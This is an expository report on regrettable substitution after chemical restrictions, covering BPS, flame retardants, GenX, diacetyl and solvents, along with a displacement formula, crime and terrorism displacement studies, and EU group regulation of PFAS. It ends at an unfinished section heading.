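Some food-contact uses of BPS can continue for now. A company that already uses a hazardous bisphenol for a specific purpose may continue until the Commission decides on its application, provided it applies for authorisation within nine months of EFSA publishing its data requirements for applicants. EFSA opened a consultation on the draft requirements in March 2026 and expects to publish the final version by January 2027, according to its page *Bisphenol A and other bisphenols*. The responsible panel's agenda for 16 September 2026 listed the text for discussion or adoption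 (EFSA, 2026). If EFSA publishes in January 2027, companies will have until October 2027 to apply.

Manufacturers have meanwhile begun to use bisphenols that toxicologists know far less about. Mhaouty-Kodja, Zalko and colleagues (2024), in *A critical review to identify data gaps and improve risk assessment*, examined six that European agencies regard as priorities, including bisphenols E, P, Z and AP. They report that toxicity data on these four are scarce, and that earlier reviewers thought some might be more hazardous than BPA.

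## Other replaced chemicals, and how often the replacement was harmful

BPS is a single case, and regulators watched it unusually closely. Companies have replaced many other hazardous chemicals. Some of the replacements were near-equivalents that caused similar harm, others caused a different harm, and others were much safer.

### Flame retardants

PentaBDE, a mixture of brominated compounds, slowed the burning of the polyurethane foam in sofas. It persists in the environment, builds up in the body and harms brain development in laboratory animals. The EU banned it in 2004, and its only American manufacturer, Great Lakes Chemical, stopped making it at the end of that year under an agreement with EPA. As a replacement, the company offered furniture makers Firemaster 550, a blend of brominated and phosphate compounds. By 2008 researchers had found the blend's brominated ingredients in American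 house dust. In 2012 a small experiment linked Firemaster 550 to weight gain and early puberty in rats whose mothers had eaten it during pregnancy and nursing.

Other foam makers used chlorinated tris, a phosphate that pyjama makers had abandoned in the late 1970s after tests showed it could cause mutations. A 2011 survey of American baby products found it in more foam samples than any other flame retardant, and California listed it as a carcinogen the same year. Dosunmu, Whiting and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing regrettable substitution through regulatory frameworks*, also call the move from pentaBDE's chemical family to phosphates a regrettable substitution, but their example is brominated tris. American regulators had banned that chemical from children's sleepwear in 1977, long before manufacturers gave up pentaBDE, so chlorinated tris is a better example.

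Manufacturers used decaBDE, a heavier member of the same family, in textiles and the plastic casings of electronics. Many replaced it with DBDPE, which has the same two fully brominated rings and differs only in joining them with two carbon atoms instead of one oxygen atom. ECHA put decaBDE on the Candidate List in December 2012, and an EU restriction took effect in March 2019. ECHA added DBDPE to the list in November 2025 (Swedish Chemicals Agency, *PRIO has been updated with information on a new substance*, 2025), nearly thirteen years after decaBDE. EU Transition Pathways reports that ECHA did so because DBDPE is very persistent and very bioaccumulative.

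ECHA's strategy on flame retardants cites DBDPE as an example of regrettable substitution, according to pinfa. That association represents makers of competing bromine-free flame retardants, so it has a commercial interest in publicising the example. Christopher Weis, a government toxicologist with less of a stake in the matter, wrote in *The Value of Alternatives Assessment* (2016) that many substitutes for certain brominated flame retardants may be as concerning as the originals.

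### PFOA and GenX

Manufacturers of fluoropolymers, the plastics used in non-stick pans, used PFOA to keep the ingredients evenly dispersed in water while the plastic formed. PFOA stays in the human body for years, and epidemiologists have linked it to kidney and testicular cancer. In 2006 eight companies agreed with EPA to work towards eliminating it by 2015. From about 2009 DuPont replaced it with a smaller fluorinated acid, HFPO-DA, whose ammonium salt is known as GenX. Laboratory animals excrete GenX much faster than PFOA, so the company had some reason to expect it to be safer.

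GenX is nevertheless extremely persistent in the environment. *An Overview of Potential Alternatives for the Multiple Uses* (Figuière, Miaz and colleagues, 2025) cites studies showing that GenX is becoming more concentrated in drinking water and can damage human health. ECHA added HFPO-DA to the Candidate List in 2019, about ten years after DuPont began the switch.

Whether GenX appears worse than PFOA, the chemical it replaced, depends on the date of the assessment, as it did with BPS and BPA. In 2021 EPA set a safe daily dose of 3 nanograms of GenX per kilogram of body weight, well below the 20 nanograms it then used for PFOA. By 2024 it had cut the PFOA figure to 0.03 nanograms, which makes GenX appear less potent than PFOA.

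Some of the GenX pollution also did not come from replacing PFOA. In 2017, North Carolina residents learned that the Cape Fear River contained GenX. Chemours, which had taken over DuPont's plant upstream, said the plant had been releasing the chemical since about 1980 as a by-product of a different process. If so, those releases were a coverage gap long before anyone restricted PFOA, and only the additional releases from using GenX in place of PFOA could count as displacement.

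### Diacetyl in butter flavouring

Diacetyl gives artificial butter flavouring much of its taste and smell. In 2000 a doctor in Missouri reported that eight former workers from one microwave-popcorn plant had bronchiolitis obliterans, an irreversible scarring of the smallest airways. Investigators from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) traced the disease to flavouring vapour.

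Some flavour makers then switched to 2,3-pentanedione. Its molecule is one carbon atom longer than diacetyl's but has the same pair of neighbouring carbon-oxygen groups, which react readily with proteins in the airways. In 2012, twelve years after the Missouri cases, NIOSH researchers reported that inhaling 2,3-pentanedione damaged rats' airways much as diacetyl did. Regulators had cleared both substances as food ingredients, but that clearance did not cover breathing their vapour all day.

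Companies replaced diacetyl because of lawsuits and publicity about sick workers. The United States had no federal workplace limit for it, so this regrettable substitution was not a case of displacement by regulation.

### Solvents that damage nerves

Mechanics spray brake cleaner on car parts to dissolve grease. Many brake cleaners used to contain chlorinated solvents, several of which are known or suspected carcinogens. During the 1990s, manufacturers sold more non-chlorinated versions in California, some containing n-hexane. In 1999 and 2000, health investigators there found nerve damage in mechanics who had used cleaners with n-hexane. *Towards Substitution of Hexane* describes the usual course of the illness.

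After months of exposure to hexane, people lose feeling in their feet and hands, and then their reflexes fade and their muscles weaken. Other solvents in the same product, such as methyl ethyl ketone, may make the damage worse, according to *Towards Substitution of Hexane as Extraction Solvent of Food Products and Ingredients*.

This harm was foreseeable, because doctors had reported nerve damage from n-hexane in Japanese factories in the 1960s, as *n-Hexane intoxication in a Chinese medicine pharmaceutical plant* recounts. The new cleaner avoided the cancer risk associated with chlorinated solvents, so a manufacturer who checked only for cancer would have approved it. Dosunmu and colleagues consider this kind of narrow comparison one of the main causes of regrettable substitution. California's ban on chlorinated solvents in automotive cleaners cannot have caused the mechanics' injuries,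 because it took effect in 2001, after they fell ill, but other rules on these solvents had been tightening for years.

In the late 1990s, factories increasingly used 1-bromopropane as a drop-in substitute for methylene chloride and trichloroethylene, and reports of severe nerve damage among workers followed within months, according to *Alternatives Assessment Frameworks*. *Neurologic Abnormalities in Workers of a 1-Bromopropane Factory* compared 23 women who worked at a plant making the chemical with 23 brewery workers of similar age. In a tuning-fork test, 15 of the plant workers and none of the brewery workers had reduced feeling in their feet.

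### Replacements that reduced harm

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were the standard refrigerants until scientists discovered that their chlorine destroys the ozone layer. Governments agreed to phase them out under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Manufacturers moved first to related gases that do less damage to ozone and then to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine. The ozone layer is now recovering, and in 2022 a United Nations scientific panel expected it to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

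Kilogram for kilogram, replacing CFCs with HFCs reduced both ozone depletion and warming. Over a century, a kilogram of HFC-134a, a common refrigerant in cars and refrigerators, causes about 1,400 times as much warming as a kilogram of carbon dioxide, compared with nearly 11,000 times for CFC-12, which it replaced. *Grouping strategies for assessing and managing persistent and mobile substances* nevertheless treats the restrictions under the Montreal Protocol as a key example of "burden shifting", in which a replacement exchanges one kind of hazard for another. HFCs became a serious problem because the world went on to use much more cooling equipment, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase them down as well.

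In the early twentieth century, match makers successfully replaced white phosphorus, which destroyed the jawbones of their workers. As governments acted against it, manufacturers switched to phosphorus sesquisulfide, which still lit easily but did not cause the disease.

Replacing the lead in petrol did some harm, but the net benefit was large. Lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and the early 1990s, mostly because refiners took lead out of petrol. MTBE, one of the additives they used instead, later contaminated groundwater in many parts of the country, so it could fairly count as a regrettable substitution.

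### Looking for a failure rate

These cases cannot show how often replacement goes wrong, because they are well known for having gone badly or well. A reliable rate would require a study that compared a representative sample of replacements with the chemicals they replaced, over enough time for slow harms to appear. Nobody appears to have published one.

The nearest thing to a survey of companies is ECHA's *Impacts of REACH restriction and authorisation on substitution in the EU* (2020). The agency sent questionnaires to 554 companies and industry associations in 2019, and 96 companies replied. They gave 131 answers about their use of hazardous substances:

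| Stage of substitution | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 45 | 34% |
| Under way | 34 | 26% |
| Planned | 38 | 29% |
| Never done and not planned | 14 | 11% |

The questionnaire asked companies what they had switched to, but the report doesn't count how many replacements proved harmful. When respondents named the benefits of switching, 44 per cent of their answers were about lower emissions of the old substance or lower worker exposure to it. Switching would bring these benefits even if the replacement were more harmful. The sample was also mostly companies that had applied for authorisation or used the affected chemicals, and fewer than one in five of those contacted replied.

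Official definitions of substitution make a failure rate harder to find because, read literally, they exclude regrettable substitutions. ECHA's report defines substitution as replacement with something less hazardous or with a different technology or way of working. *Advancing REACH* (2021), published by Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, uses a similar definition.

Sweden has better data, because companies there must report every year the hazardous chemicals they make or import. ECHA's *Causal impacts of the REACH Authorisation process* (2021) used Swedish records on 97 substances from 1992 to 2016. By 2016, 36 of them were on the Authorisation List and the others were only on the Candidate List. ECHA used the trends in the second group to estimate how much of the first group Swedish companies would have used without the stricter listing. Actual volumes were about 41 per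 cent lower than this estimate, though the 90 per cent confidence interval was wide, from 3 to 64 per cent.

This is good evidence that listing reduces the use of listed chemicals, but it does not show what companies used instead. A substitute outside the 97 substances would not appear in the data. If companies had switched from a chemical on the Authorisation List to one on the Candidate List, the comparison group would have grown and the method would have overstated the fall in use.

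The EU-wide figures have the same limitation, since they also fall when a factory switches to a harmful but unlisted chemical. Lisam's *New Report on Volumes of Chemicals Subject to Authorization* (2022) gives ECHA figures showing that the combined volume of substances subject to authorisation was 45 per cent lower in 2021 than in 2010. ECHA's *Socio-economic impacts of REACH authorisations* (2021) reports that companies that had come up for review under 24 authorisations had cut the volume they applied for from 19,000 tonnes to 900. Massachusetts has required large users of listed toxic chemicals to report their use and plan reductions since about 1990, and its measures of progress have the same limitation because they are also based mainly on the quantities of listed chemicals.

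An indicator from the European Environment Agency comes closer to measuring how often replacements are harmful. It compares market growth for substances at different levels of hazard. However, it does not track absolute volumes or people's exposure, and it would count a harmful substitute among the less hazardous substances if no authority had classified it yet.

Figuière and colleagues catalogued 325 applications of PFAS, the fluorinated chemicals that the EU may restrict as a group, and found 530 PFAS-free alternatives. After screening these for safety, performance and availability, they judged that potentially suitable alternatives existed for 40 applications. They found no alternative for 83. The remaining 202 applications, about three-fifths of the total, have alternatives, but none that passed all the checks. These figures do not show which alternatives companies adopted, so they cannot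 be used to calculate a failure rate either.

The safety check in that study also relied on lists. Figuière and colleagues called an alternative a regrettable substitute if it was on one of five official lists, such as the Candidate List, and a potential one if it was only on another list of concern. They used the lists as of May 2023, before ECHA had listed DBDPE, so DBDPE would not have received the stricter label. Official lists are far from complete. The European Commission estimated in 2006 that about 1,500 substances had known properties of very high concern, but by June 2024 the Candidate List covered only about 450, according to *Multiple-Criteria Decision Analysis for Assessments of Chemical Alternatives (MCDA-ACA)*.

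Dosunmu and colleagues interviewed 31 people from industry, government, consultancies, universities and campaign groups between November 2024 and March 2025 about how regulation could prevent regrettable substitution. Such interviews are useful for collecting explanations but not for estimating how common the problem is. The researchers state that their interviews do not support statistical generalisation.

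Without a representative count, famous failures can distort people's impressions. Suppose that companies make 100 replacements, of which 10 are harmful. Toxicologists study 20 of the 100, choosing widely used chemicals that resemble known poisons, and find 8 of the harmful ones. Their papers will show a failure rate of 40 per cent, four times the true rate. Dividing the 8 confirmed failures by all 100 replacements gives 8 per cent, which is too low because 2 harmful chemicals remain among the 80 that nobody studied. Recent replacements add to this underestimate, since a survey taken five years after manufacturers adopted DBDPE would probably have counted it as a success.

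### What separates good replacements from bad ones

The cases do suggest that a replacement is more likely to go wrong when a company swaps one molecule for another than when it changes the material, process or product so that it no longer needs a chemical to do that job. A garage, for example, can buy a different solvent for cleaning brakes or wash them with water and detergent. In 2013 California changed its fire test for furniture so that manufacturers could pass it without adding flame retardants to the foam, which removed the main reason to look for a successor to pentaBDE.

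Companies usually prefer the new molecule because switching to it is cheaper and faster. In ECHA's survey, 77 per cent of the substitutions that took less than three years had one-off costs below €100,000 or none. Among those that took more than seven years, 22 per cent cost over €50 million, often because the company had to build or upgrade a plant. Aircraft makers must also test and certify new parts, and one company that plated components said its biggest customer insisted on chromium even though a workable alternative existed.

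*Integrate & balance aspects for safe and sustainable innovation* advises companies to be suspicious of drop-in substitutes, because they often belong to the same chemical class as the original and may share its hazards. This is a sensible starting assumption, but similar chemicals are not always similarly harmful. Adding one carbon atom to diacetyl gives 2,3-pentanedione, which keeps the reactive part of the molecule and causes much the same damage. But n-heptane, which has one more carbon atom than n-hexane, is far less toxic to nerves because the body turns much less of it into the kind of by-product that attacks them. A small change can work well if scientists understand how the original does its harm. HFCs succeeded in protecting ozone because chemists knew that chlorine was responsible and removed it. Even then, the replacement can cause a different kind of harm, as n-hexane did to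 the mechanics who used it.

Testing before adoption helps most when it covers hazards other than the one that prompted the change. An inhalation study in rats could have exposed the problem with 2,3-pentanedione before flavour makers adopted it, and a search of the medical literature would have been enough for n-hexane. Because REACH requires little data on substances sold in small amounts, a new substitute may lack data on long-term toxicity and harm to the developing fetus. Dosunmu and colleagues want regulators to require early screening of any alternative to a listed substance, whatever its tonnage, partly with computer models and laboratory tests that cost less than full animal studies. Such screening would probably catch a close relative of a known hazard more reliably than a solvent that damages nerves only after months of exposure.

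Review before sale does not guarantee a safe replacement either. EPA examined GenX as a new chemical in 2009 and allowed DuPont to make it under an order that limited releases and required further tests. Testing can also put the better-studied product at a disadvantage. A manufacturer of DINP, a plasticiser that replaces the reproductive toxicant DEHP, told ECHA that hazard assessments of DINP were holding back the switch from DEHP. Meanwhile, the manufacturer was losing customers to an alternative imported from Asia that nobody was assessing under REACH.

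## When restricting one item reduces total harm

A restriction that people obey reduces the harm from the restricted item, but whether it reduces total harm depends on what they use instead. A few common factors account for much of the difference in how the chemical cases ended. These factors can also be examined in other fields, such as crime and terrorism, where researchers have tried for decades to measure displacement.

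### Four conditions for displacement

A restriction is most likely to move harm to an unlisted item when four conditions hold:

- **Demand remains.** People still want the job done that the restricted item did.
- **A near-equivalent exists.** An unlisted item can do that job.
- **The near-equivalent is the easy choice.** It is cheaper than the other options, or attracts less scrutiny.
- **Usefulness and harm are linked.** The property that makes the item useful also makes it harmful.

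BPS in receipts met all four conditions. Shops still wanted printed receipts, BPS was legal and cheap, and the phenol groups that develop the dye also act on hormone receptors. By contrast, California removed much of the demand for flame retardants in foam when it changed its fire test for furniture.

Demand, availability and ease of switching determine how much use moves to the substitute. If the property that makes the restricted item useful also makes it harmful, a substitute that shares the property is likely to cause the same harm. A substitute can still be dangerous when its usefulness and harm are unrelated, as n-hexane in brake cleaner was.

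### The arithmetic

Suppose a restriction stops a share *c* of the original use. For each unit stopped, people use *d* units of a substitute, and each of those units does *h* times as much harm as a unit of the original. If total harm was 1 before the restriction, the remaining original use now causes 1 − *c*, and the substitute adds *cdh*. Total harm therefore falls by

1 − (1 − *c*) − *cdh* = *c*(1 − *dh*).

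The table applies this to three substitutes that differ only in how harmful they are.

| *c* | *d* | *h* | Change in total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | falls by 76% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | falls by 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.5 | rises by 18% |

A regulator who measured only the listed item would report a 90 per cent reduction in every row. Whenever *dh* is greater than 1, the restriction increases total harm, and stricter enforcement increases it further. In the bottom row, stopping all of the original use would increase total harm by 20 per cent instead of 18.

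Better enforcement also achieves little when the substitute is nearly as harmful as the original. In the middle row, stopping the last tenth of the original use would raise the reduction in harm only from 25 to 28 per cent, while halving use of the substitute would raise it to 58 per cent.

The value of *d* can exceed 1 if people need more of a weaker substitute, or if a cheap one encourages them to use more. But *d* should include only the use that the restriction caused. People would have bought many more refrigerators and air conditioners even if governments had never restricted CFCs, so *d* should exclude most of the later growth in HFC use.

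For thermal paper, dividing the above-trend sales of BPS paper in 2019 by that year's fall in sales of BPA paper gives a *d* of about 0.7. If BPS paper is exactly as harmful as BPA paper, the switch removed about 30 per cent of the harm from the BPA paper that went out of use. If it is 0.32 times as harmful, which is the average relative potency of BPS in the cell studies, the switch removed 78 per cent. If it is more than about 1.4 times as harmful, the switch increased total harm. These figures ignore the harm from other developers used in thermal paper.

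The formula assumes that harm rises in proportion to use and that all harms can be measured on one scale. When a garage replaces a cancer risk with a risk of nerve damage, someone has to decide how many cases of nerve damage are as bad as one case of cancer.

### Deciding before the harm is known

Regulators can often estimate *c* and *d* in advance. They know roughly how many companies will comply, and manufacturers can usually predict what their customers will buy, as the European paper makers did with BPS. Estimating *h* is much harder because it may require long-term studies of a substance that few people have used.

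A regulator can still decide without knowing the exact value of *h*, because total harm falls whenever *h* is less than 1/*d*. If people use 0.8 units of the substitute for each unit stopped, the restriction reduces total harm as long as the substitute is less than 1.25 times as harmful as the original. An expert may be able to judge whether *h* could plausibly exceed 1.25 without knowing whether it is 0.3 or 0.9.

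Regulators usually list a substance because they have evidence that it is unusually harmful, so a randomly chosen alternative would probably be safer. But manufacturers often choose a chemically similar substitute. When data on that substitute is lacking, it is more reasonable to start by assuming it is about as harmful as the listed substance than to treat the lack of data as a sign of safety.

An estimate based only on the most likely outcome can miss a small chance of a very bad one. Suppose a substitute has an 80 per cent chance of being 0.2 times as harmful as the original and a 20 per cent chance of being four times as harmful. With *c* at 0.9 and *d* at 0.8, total harm would fall by 76 per cent in the first case and almost triple in the second. The expected fall is only 21 per cent.

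If the regulator tested the substitute first and restricted the original only if the substitute proved safer, the expected fall in annual harm would rise to 60 per cent. The original would continue to do its full harm during, say, three years of tests, but the better decision would make up for that loss in less than two more years. Restricting the original at once while testing the substitute would be better still, provided the regulator could act quickly on a bad result. The EU took twelve years from its first restriction on BPA to list BPS, so this option may not be available in practice.

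### Displacement of crime

A company that sells till rolls does not benefit from disrupting people's hormones, whereas a burglar gains what the victim loses, and a terrorist chooses an attack because it will hurt or frighten people. When people intend harm, any alternative that is useful to them is also harmful, so the main uncertainty is how many offenders will look for one.

Criminologists have studied this mostly through situational crime prevention, which makes particular crimes harder to commit, for example with better locks or lighting, without trying to change offenders' characters. Critics have long argued that determined offenders will go elsewhere, which would put *d* close to 1. In interviews with burglars in the 1980s, however, only 43 per cent said they would look for another opportunity if something prevented a burglary.

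Prevention measures can even reduce crime they don't target. In *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, Clarke and Weisburd call this the reverse of displacement and suggest two reasons. Offenders may not know where the extra risk ends, or they may believe that crimes of that type are no longer worth the effort. When this happens, *d* in the formula is negative and total harm falls by more than *c*.

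Guerette and Bowers compared displacement with diffusion in a 2009 review. They found 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention that allowed some test for either, with more than 570 separate tests in total. *The Evidence on Displacement*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, gives the results by type.

| What offenders might change | Tests | Displacement | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
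| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All tests | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Displacement and diffusion were about equally common overall, but only because of the tests of place. In the other 300 tests, displacement appeared in 28 per cent and diffusion in 17 per cent. Moving from a listed item to an unlisted one is more like changing the target, method or type of crime than moving to another street, so the overall figures probably understate how common displacement is when items are restricted by list.

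These percentages are also based on counts of findings and don't measure the size of the effects. Two reviewers independently recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises readers to treat the numbers as a general guide. Guerette and Bowers could compare effect sizes in only 13 studies. In those, when crime moved to nearby areas, it tended to rise there by less than it fell in the target area.

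To separate displacement from background change, researchers compare the treated area with a surrounding ring and with a control area too far away to be affected. Suppose that after a burglary scheme begins, burglaries fall from 100 to 60 on the treated estate and rise from 50 to 58 in the ring around it. If nothing else changed, the scheme prevented 40 burglaries and displaced 8, so *d* is 0.2. But suppose burglaries also fell by 10 per cent in the control area. Without the scheme, the estate would then have had about 90 burglaries and the ring about 45. The scheme therefore prevented 30 and displaced 13, so *d* is 0.43 rather than 0.2.

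Bowers and Johnson turned this comparison into a standard measure, the weighted displacement quotient, in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects* (2003). It divides the change in crime in the ring by the change in the treated area, after adjusting both for the control area. The measure makes sense only if crime fell in the treated area, because a scheme that prevented no crime there could not have displaced any.

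Later research mostly supports the finding that crime seldom just moves to nearby streets. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* reviewed 43 studies of areas larger than the usual few blocks and found displacement uncommon there too.

A large randomised trial in Bogotá, however, had a different result. The city increased police patrols and services such as street lighting on some high-crime streets, and Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021) found in *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* that much of the crime moved to neighbouring streets. Their confidence intervals suggest that the two policies did not reduce total crime by more than 2 or 3 per cent. A small displacement effect spread over many streets is hard to detect in a small study, so some earlier evaluations may have missed it.

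Property crime in Bogotá moved most easily to other streets. Blattman and colleagues found only suggestive evidence that homicides and rapes fell by about 5 per cent across the city. They propose that a thief has a lasting motive and will try another street, while someone about to commit a crime of passion may never do so if the moment passes.

That agrees with the three factors the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing uses to predict displacement: how motivated offenders are, how familiar they are with the alternatives, and how many opportunities are within reach. Career criminals and people supporting an addiction are more likely to switch than casual offenders, and they usually switch to something close to what they already know. A shoplifter who occasionally steals from a local supermarket will probably not travel across town when it improves its security.

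### Airport metal detectors

Terrorist groups are an extreme case of lasting motivation. In January 1973, American airports began screening all passengers, after dozens of hijackings in the preceding years. *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking* (Landes, 1978) found that hijackings then declined substantially. But the police also caught every hijacker between 1973 and 1976, and courts imposed sentences averaging almost 30 years, so screening was not the only new deterrent. Landes studied only hijackings, so his results could not show whether attackers had switched to other kinds of attack.

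*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) analyzes quarterly counts of several types of international terrorist attack from 1968 to 1988. It uses a vector autoregression, which predicts the number of attacks of each type from the recent numbers of every type. This accounts for existing trends and for the tendency of some types to rise or fall together. The model also includes a variable for each security policy, to estimate how much the counts changed once the policy was in force.

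Enders and Sandler found that metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased other hostage-taking, along with assassinations. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* describes kidnappings and other hostage-taking as replacing hijackings one for one, which would make *d* about 1.

However, the method lacks a control group of attackers, because the new security potentially affected every airline passenger in the world. If militant groups became more active in the 1970s for political reasons, and the earlier counts did not predict it, the estimated effect of metal detectors could include some of that increase.

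A later review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley combined five studies of airport security. According to CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of programme evaluations, they estimated that the security measures led to about 6 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per unit of time. The effect on total attacks was not statistically significant. This is consistent with other attacks fully replacing hijackings but does not prove it, because imprecise data can also produce an insignificant result. Four of the five studies covered much the same years, 1968 to 1988, so they are not independent evidence.

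Counting attacks also leaves out how much harm each one does. When the United States fortified its embassies, attackers turned to people outside the protected buildings. According to the US National Science Foundation, Sandler concluded that this may have led to fewer recorded incidents but more human suffering. In the formula, that would mean *d* was below 1 and *h* was above 1.

Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, re-examined the effect of the metal detectors using a different source, the Global Terrorism Database. They found a mixture of displacement and diffusion instead of a general shift to other attacks, and they argue that the outcome depends on the features of each type of attack. However, the database begins in 1970, so it covers only three years before the screening started.

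Research on the much larger security effort after the attacks of 11 September 2001 is also mixed. *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism* (Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall, 2018) found no support for an increase in attacks on American targets abroad, which would be expected if stronger protection within the United States had displaced terrorism.

Two years later, the same researchers' *A Deadlier Post-9/11 Terrorism Landscape for the USA Abroad* (Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall, 2020) found that the share of attacks on American targets abroad that killed someone rose from 23 per cent before October 2001 to about 64 per cent afterwards. The share did not change significantly for attacks on non-American targets, the study's comparison group.

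The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan explain much of the increase. Without those two countries, the increase was 18 percentage points instead of 41. The share of attacks that are deadly can also rise without more people dying. If better security discouraged amateurs from minor attacks but did not stop the most capable groups, a larger share of the remaining attacks would be fatal. To distinguish this effect from displacement, researchers would need to compare the number of deaths as well as the share of attacks that were deadly.

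### What a claim of displacement needs

A convincing claim of displacement needs repeated measurements from before and after the restriction, a comparison group, and a measure of the harm that is said to have increased.

The series has to be long enough to show the earlier trend. It should also show that the restriction reduced the listed activity and that unlisted activity rose at about the same time or soon after.

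The comparison group might be a country that did not adopt the rule, or customers the rule did not cover, as long as they faced the same prices, fashions and technology. The rule must also leave the comparison group's behaviour unchanged, which it may not have done in ECHA's Swedish study of authorisation.

Investigators most often lack the measure of adjacent harm, as with cashiers who handle BPS receipts. Tracking the people involved, as well as the totals, also helps. After police closed a street-corner marijuana market in Newport News, Virginia, some people claimed it had moved to another drug market nearby. But that market sold heroin, and observers saw none of the former marijuana dealers there.

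A claim that no displacement occurred needs the same evidence. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing points out that offenders may move to a place that supplies no data, or to crimes that victims rarely report. An AI developer that recorded misuse only in its listed categories would miss a similar shift, because its figures would improve whether misuse had stopped or had moved to an unlisted category.

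## Regulating chemicals by group, property or purpose

Regulators can prevent some regrettable substitutions by writing rules that do not depend on a substance's name. A rule can cover every molecule with a certain structure, every substance with a certain harmful property, or every use that society could do without. It can also ban any chemical intended for a forbidden purpose. All of these rules can apply to a substance that no official has heard of, but somebody still has to decide whether they cover it.

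### Reasoning from tested to untested relatives

A group restriction covers a family of substances. Most members of a large family lack full toxicity data, so the regulator needs a reason to believe they behave like the few that scientists have tested. The usual method is read-across, which predicts a property of one substance from data on a similar one. Nordic Council of Ministers (2025) describes two versions. In the analogue approach, an assessor fills a gap for one substance with data from one or a few very close relatives. In the category approach, the assessor looks for a regular pattern across a larger group and uses it to fill gaps for several members at once. Either way, each prediction applies to only one property, since two solvents that irritate the skin equally may still differ in their effects on a fetus.

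Companies already rely on this reasoning when it saves them tests. They use read-across for at least one of the required results for about 23 per cent of substances registered under REACH. In *From BPA to BPZ*, a report for the campaign group CHEM Trust, Howard (2018) argues that regulators should be able to use the same reasoning to restrict chemicals, by assuming that an untested member of a group is as harmful as the most toxic member known. CHEM Trust would allow an exception if a company had good data showing that its chemical lacks the harmful properties, according to IPEN's *New ChemTrust Report*. The proposal would reverse current practice, under which a substance usually stays on the market if data are lacking.

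The assumption overstates the danger of a family's safer members. A regulator would have had to treat n-heptane as a nerve poison like n-hexane until evidence showed that it is much safer. But a company that wants to sell n-heptane can pay for that evidence, whereas a mechanic who uses n-hexane cannot easily find out that it is dangerous.

Regulation by group can also allow for known differences between substances. The EU classifies about 140 nickel substances. It lists nearly all nickel compounds as known human carcinogens, but metallic nickel and nickel tetracarbonyl only as suspected ones.

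Which chemicals a group covers depends on how officials define it, as the bisphenols show. ECHA's *Assessment of regulatory needs* (2021) includes both chemicals with the basic bisphenol structure and derivatives in which something else is attached to the hydroxyl groups. D-8, a developer that paper makers use in receipts, is BPS with one of its two hydroxyl groups capped in this way, so a definition that required two free hydroxyl groups would have excluded it.

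ECHA also excluded some brominated bisphenols used as flame retardants and molecules with a molecular weight above 600, a limit that the Nordic Council of Ministers calls arbitrary. That left 148 substances. ECHA (2022) recommended restricting 34 of them and said the number might change as data on the others came in. The group assessment therefore produced another list, though a much longer one than a regulator would have reached by studying one bisphenol at a time. Later that year, Germany proposed restricting BPA and similar bisphenols, but withdrew the proposal for revision.

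The Nordic Council of Ministers advises regulators to begin with the broadest group possible and divide it only when the data show real differences. It also warns against leaving out a substance because nobody currently uses or regulates it, since that substance may be the next substitute.

### The EU proposal on PFAS

The EU first restricted PFAS in narrow groups. Its ban on PFOA, which has eight carbon atoms, took effect in 2020. Restrictions on related acids with nine to fourteen carbons followed in 2023, and in 2024 the Commission adopted a restriction on PFHxA, which has six. Manufacturers could still switch to molecules of other lengths or shapes, as DuPont had done with GenX.

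In January 2023, Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden proposed a single restriction on almost all PFAS. According to Mondaq's *RAC And Draft SEAC Opinions Support REACH PFAS Restriction With Targeted Derogations* (2026), it covers any substance with at least one fully fluorinated methyl or methylene carbon, which has three or two fluorine atoms and no hydrogen, chlorine, bromine or iodine. More than 10,000 known substances meet this definition. The five countries proposed the restriction mainly because these substances persist, so they left out a few subgroups that break down completely.

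A chemist can tell from a new molecule's formula whether it meets this definition. GenX does, and so does HFC-134a, the refrigerant that replaced CFC-12. Inspectors have a harder task because no laboratory can test a jacket for 10,000 substances separately. The 2023 proposal therefore included a limit based on total fluorine, which would let inspectors act on a PFAS even if no laboratory had a specific test for it. If a product contained more than 50 milligrams of fluorine per kilogram, the company would have to show on request where the fluorine came from.

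ECHA's risk committee supported the restriction in March 2026 and estimated that a comprehensive ban would cut PFAS emissions by about 96 per cent over 30 years (Mondaq, *ECHA Committees Advance Broad PFAS Restriction Under REACH*, 2026). The socio-economic committee considered a full, immediate ban disproportionate because some uses have no good alternative yet. In its final opinion, adopted on 19 November 2026, it supported a group ban with exemptions for particular uses and, generally, an 18-month transition (Greenberg Traurig, *EU-Wide PFAS Restrictions Move Forward Under REACH*, 2026).

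The breadth of the proposal made it slow to evaluate. Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction* (2026) puts the formal process at almost five and a half years from July 2021, when the five countries registered their intention. Even so, the socio-economic committee did not assess eight sectors in detail, including printing, machinery, explosives and military uses. It recommended exempting every use in those sectors for a limited time until they are evaluated. It also said other uses might deserve exemptions, but it lacked the data to specify them.

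No general ban was in force at the start of December 2026. Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) reports that the Commission's proposal was due in early 2027 and that industry was lobbying for as many exemptions as possible. Under a group ban, companies have to justify each use they want to keep, so the regulator no longer has to build a case against each substance.

The ban will also need better enforcement than the existing rules have had. The European Court of Auditors complained in November 2026 that companies had never registered most PFAS, which left the EU with little information about their hazards. A third of member states carried out no checks, according to onvista's *EU-Behörde schlägt neue Regeln für Ewigkeitschemikalien vor* (2026).

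### The objection that groups include harmless members

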